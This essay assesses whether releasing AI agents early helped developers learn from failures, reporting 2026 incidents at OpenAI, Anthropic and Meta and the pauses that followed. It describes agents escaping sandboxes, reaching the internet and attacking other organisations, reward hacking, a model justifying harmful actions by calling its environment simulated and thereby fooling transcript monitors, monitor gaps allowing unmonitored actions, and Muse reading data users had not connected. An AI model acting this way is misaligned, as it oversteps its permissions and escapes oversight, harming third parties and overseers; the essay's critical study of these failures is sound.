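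Anthropic had fewer warnings because it was not looking where they would have appeared. In a letter to the company, published by the office of US Representative Casar, lawmakers noted that the earliest incident then known, from April, had gone undetected for about three months. Anthropic began its review on 23 July, two days after OpenAI disclosed its own failure. The lawmakers argued that nothing in Anthropic's reply suggested its own systems would ever have caught the incidents. Anthropic later found a January incident that had gone unnoticed for more than six months.

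Anthropic then searched about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as severe. That is reassuring about the scale of the problem, but it also shows how much of a company's agent activity can go unreviewed. A company can learn from small failures only if it finds them, and if it monitors its customers' agents more closely than its own, it will learn mainly from failures of its customers' agents.

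### How the incidents bear on the earlier launches

The incidents are poor evidence that the safeguards on released products failed. No user was watching a screen, approving payments or deciding whether to continue. OpenAI and Anthropic had also turned off the cybersecurity safeguards on their released models to measure what the models could do without them.

OpenAI claims that its production guardrails would have detected the Hugging Face activity as unsafe. Anthropic replayed its three main incidents and found that the cyber classifiers on Claude Fable 5 would have blocked all of them, and that the auto mode classifiers in Claude Code would have blocked two. Each company was judging its own safeguards on cases it had already studied, so the results may overstate how well the safeguards work. Still, Anthropic developed auto mode partly from records of how customers use Claude Code. Public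 release therefore helped to produce a safeguard that could stop some severe misbehaviour, although Anthropic had not applied it where the misbehaviour occurred.

Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges that the company already used sandboxes or auto mode's classifiers on its most autonomous internal agents but had not extended these protections to evaluations, especially those that outside partners ran. For evaluations, it had relied largely on one layer of defence, the configuration of the test environment. Throughout 2025, Anthropic and OpenAI had told customers that agents need several layers because any one of them can fail.

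Anthropic also had not applied another lesson from its products across the company. Auto mode's classifier is not given Claude's explanations, but Anthropic's new transcript monitors are given the model's reasoning. A test showed that they would have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's repeated claim to be in a simulation led them to treat the incident as having no real consequences.

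Other causes of the incidents lay in training, which the companies could have learned little about from customers. One is *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score without doing the assigned task. To test its importance, Anthropic trained a model on 80 real exercises that models had cheated on or could cheat on. In simulations, this model tended to break out of its sandbox and attack other organisations' systems. It misbehaved more than it had before this training, and more than several of Anthropic's public models. The experiment shows that faulty exercises can produce such behaviour, but not that they caused the incidents. Anthropic later looked for a single root cause of Mythos 5's biased reasoning and found none.

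The company had known about reward hacking, and had been building tools to detect it, since Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025. Early knowledge of the problem was not enough to control it, because by spring 2026 the company's production of training exercises had outgrown its staff's capacity to check them.

This counts against a broad reading of Anthropic's prediction. When Anthropic assessed the incidents, it found that Claude was reckless in pursuit of a task and tended to interpret evidence in whatever way justified carrying on. It had described milder forms of both faults in earlier system cards, and Claude Code's unauthorised steps in engineering work look like a mild form of the same recklessness. Anthropic therefore encountered the problem when the stakes were low but had not solved it by the time they were high, and its checks before release did not show how severe it had become.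 Anthropic's 2024 argument was about computer use, so a defender could say that the company predicted progress only on problems such as prompt injection. But a prediction that leaves out the agents' most dangerous behaviour is a much weaker reason for releasing them early.

Newer models did somewhat better in a simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of runs, while Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1 did so in about 30%. Anthropic is cautious about the comparison because the newer models took the harmful action only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated.

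OpenAI had known since its WebGPT research in 2021 that a model with web access could do harm during training. Releasing Operator to customers would not have made that danger clearer.

### A product launched after the lessons

Meta's agent Muse is a test of whether lessons from one company's release reach another. Muse launched in September 2026 and passed 10 million downloads within weeks. The Straits Times' *As Meta bets big on Muse AI agent, early safety mishaps surface* carries a Reuters investigation based on more than two dozen internal posts by Meta employees. Some employees received bank balances that were not theirs. Another received a reminder about a message in Signal, an encrypted messaging app that she had never connected to Muse. A colleague found that the agent had permission by default to read notifications on Android phones, and Reuters reproduced the access with help from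 Signal and the AI Now Institute.

Meta called these "isolated incidents". It said that Muse can reach other apps only if users explicitly grant permission, and that in many of the apparent mix-ups between accounts, the model had made up the information. That may well explain the bank balances, but the reminder referred to a real message. A year earlier, Anthropic had let users of its Chrome pilot choose which sites Claude could work on, and had promised to share what it learned with developers building on its API. Meta had not promised to learn from small releases, so its problems do not refute the predictions of the companies that had, but they do suggest that one developer's caution mainly protects its own customers.

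### The pauses of 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic stopped or delayed some of their work during the year, both before and after the disclosures.

| Date | Company | What it stopped or delayed | Reason it gave |
|---|---|---|---|
| February | Anthropic | Discarded three days of training on Mythos Preview | Signs of reward hacking |
| April | Anthropic | Froze changes to its training exercises for about a month | Faults were outpacing its checks |
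| Before 20 July | OpenAI | Paused staff access to its long-running model | Failures that its tests had missed |
| July and August | OpenAI | Delayed training runs of frontier models | The Hugging Face breach |
| August | Anthropic | Paused outside cybersecurity tests of unreleased models, and higher-risk training for several weeks | The incidents disclosed in July |
| 20 September to 1 October | OpenAI | Paused training and internal use of its frontier models | A research model had reached the internet |

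Anthropic's April freeze was the most thorough of these measures. The company flagged more than 10% of the exercises it was using and brought them back only after they were fixed. It also moved about 150 product engineers to security, reliability and privacy, and its product teams stopped work on most new features. But one of the incidents it later disclosed happened that same month, and nobody noticed it at the time.

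During its September pause, OpenAI had teams of agents attack its own defences. In The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns*, the company says the agents found previously unknown flaws that let them escape sandboxes and reach the live internet. OpenAI repaired these flaws and found no easy way for agents to reach the internet without its monitors detecting them. METR and Redwood Research, another outside safety group, reported on 22 October that a pilot review earlier in the year had found further weaknesses, including one that could have let agents take hundreds of actions unmonitored. OpenAI told the two groups it had patched every flaw that affected its production safeguards, but they had not verified the repairs.

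In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued in his essay "We Must Pace the Frontier" that the whole industry should slow down. IBTimes UK's *Rogue AI Agents Spark Cyber Fears* quotes his warning that within 6 to 12 months a more capable group of agents, behaving as OpenAI's had, could take over "the entire internet with a persistent botnet" (a network of hijacked computers). He put the possible damage at hundreds of billions of dollars and called for stronger safeguards and more cooperation. This is a forecast, and Amodei's company competes with OpenAI. If he is even roughly right, developers have about as much time left to learn from small failures as Anthropic took to notice its January incident.

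Anthropic says it can choose safety over speed within the company by itself, but that pacing the whole field requires coordination between government and industry that others can verify. Its conduct fits this distinction. In February, it dropped its pledge to pause in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, and within six months it paused some work though no pledge required it to. A voluntary pause can work as well as a promised one while it lasts, but the company alone decides when it starts and ends.

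### Whether restraint had lapsed

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI on 16 November 2026 for creating a public nuisance and for unfair competition. He called the Hugging Face breach the "predictable result" of a culture that puts growth and rapid development ahead of safety (CBS News, *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*). He alleges in the complaint that OpenAI had publicly disclosed 27 losses of control but told investigators of more than 80. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out for a problem every major AI laboratory has identified. No court has tested the allegations, and the losses of control in the larger figure were not necessarily all successful attacks.

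OpenAI restarted its tests on 7 July, when it had evidence of a serious break-in to its own systems and did not yet understand what the agents were doing. Other laboratories have the same problem, but that does not explain the decision to restart, and on that narrow point the charge of lapsed caution is convincing. Anthropic, in contrast, had begun to slow down and repair its training months before it knew of any breach. Its failure was inattention, since it had strengthened most of its internal systems but left the tests of its most dangerous models with too little protection.

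The pauses don't show that a company was careful, because a careless one would also stop after an accident it had to explain in public. Its response to the next warning is better evidence. In July, 11 days passed between the agents' escape to the internet and the alert that led OpenAI to them. On 20 September, according to California's complaint, OpenAI detected an escape within minutes, but the run was not set to stop automatically and continued for two more hours before a person stepped in.
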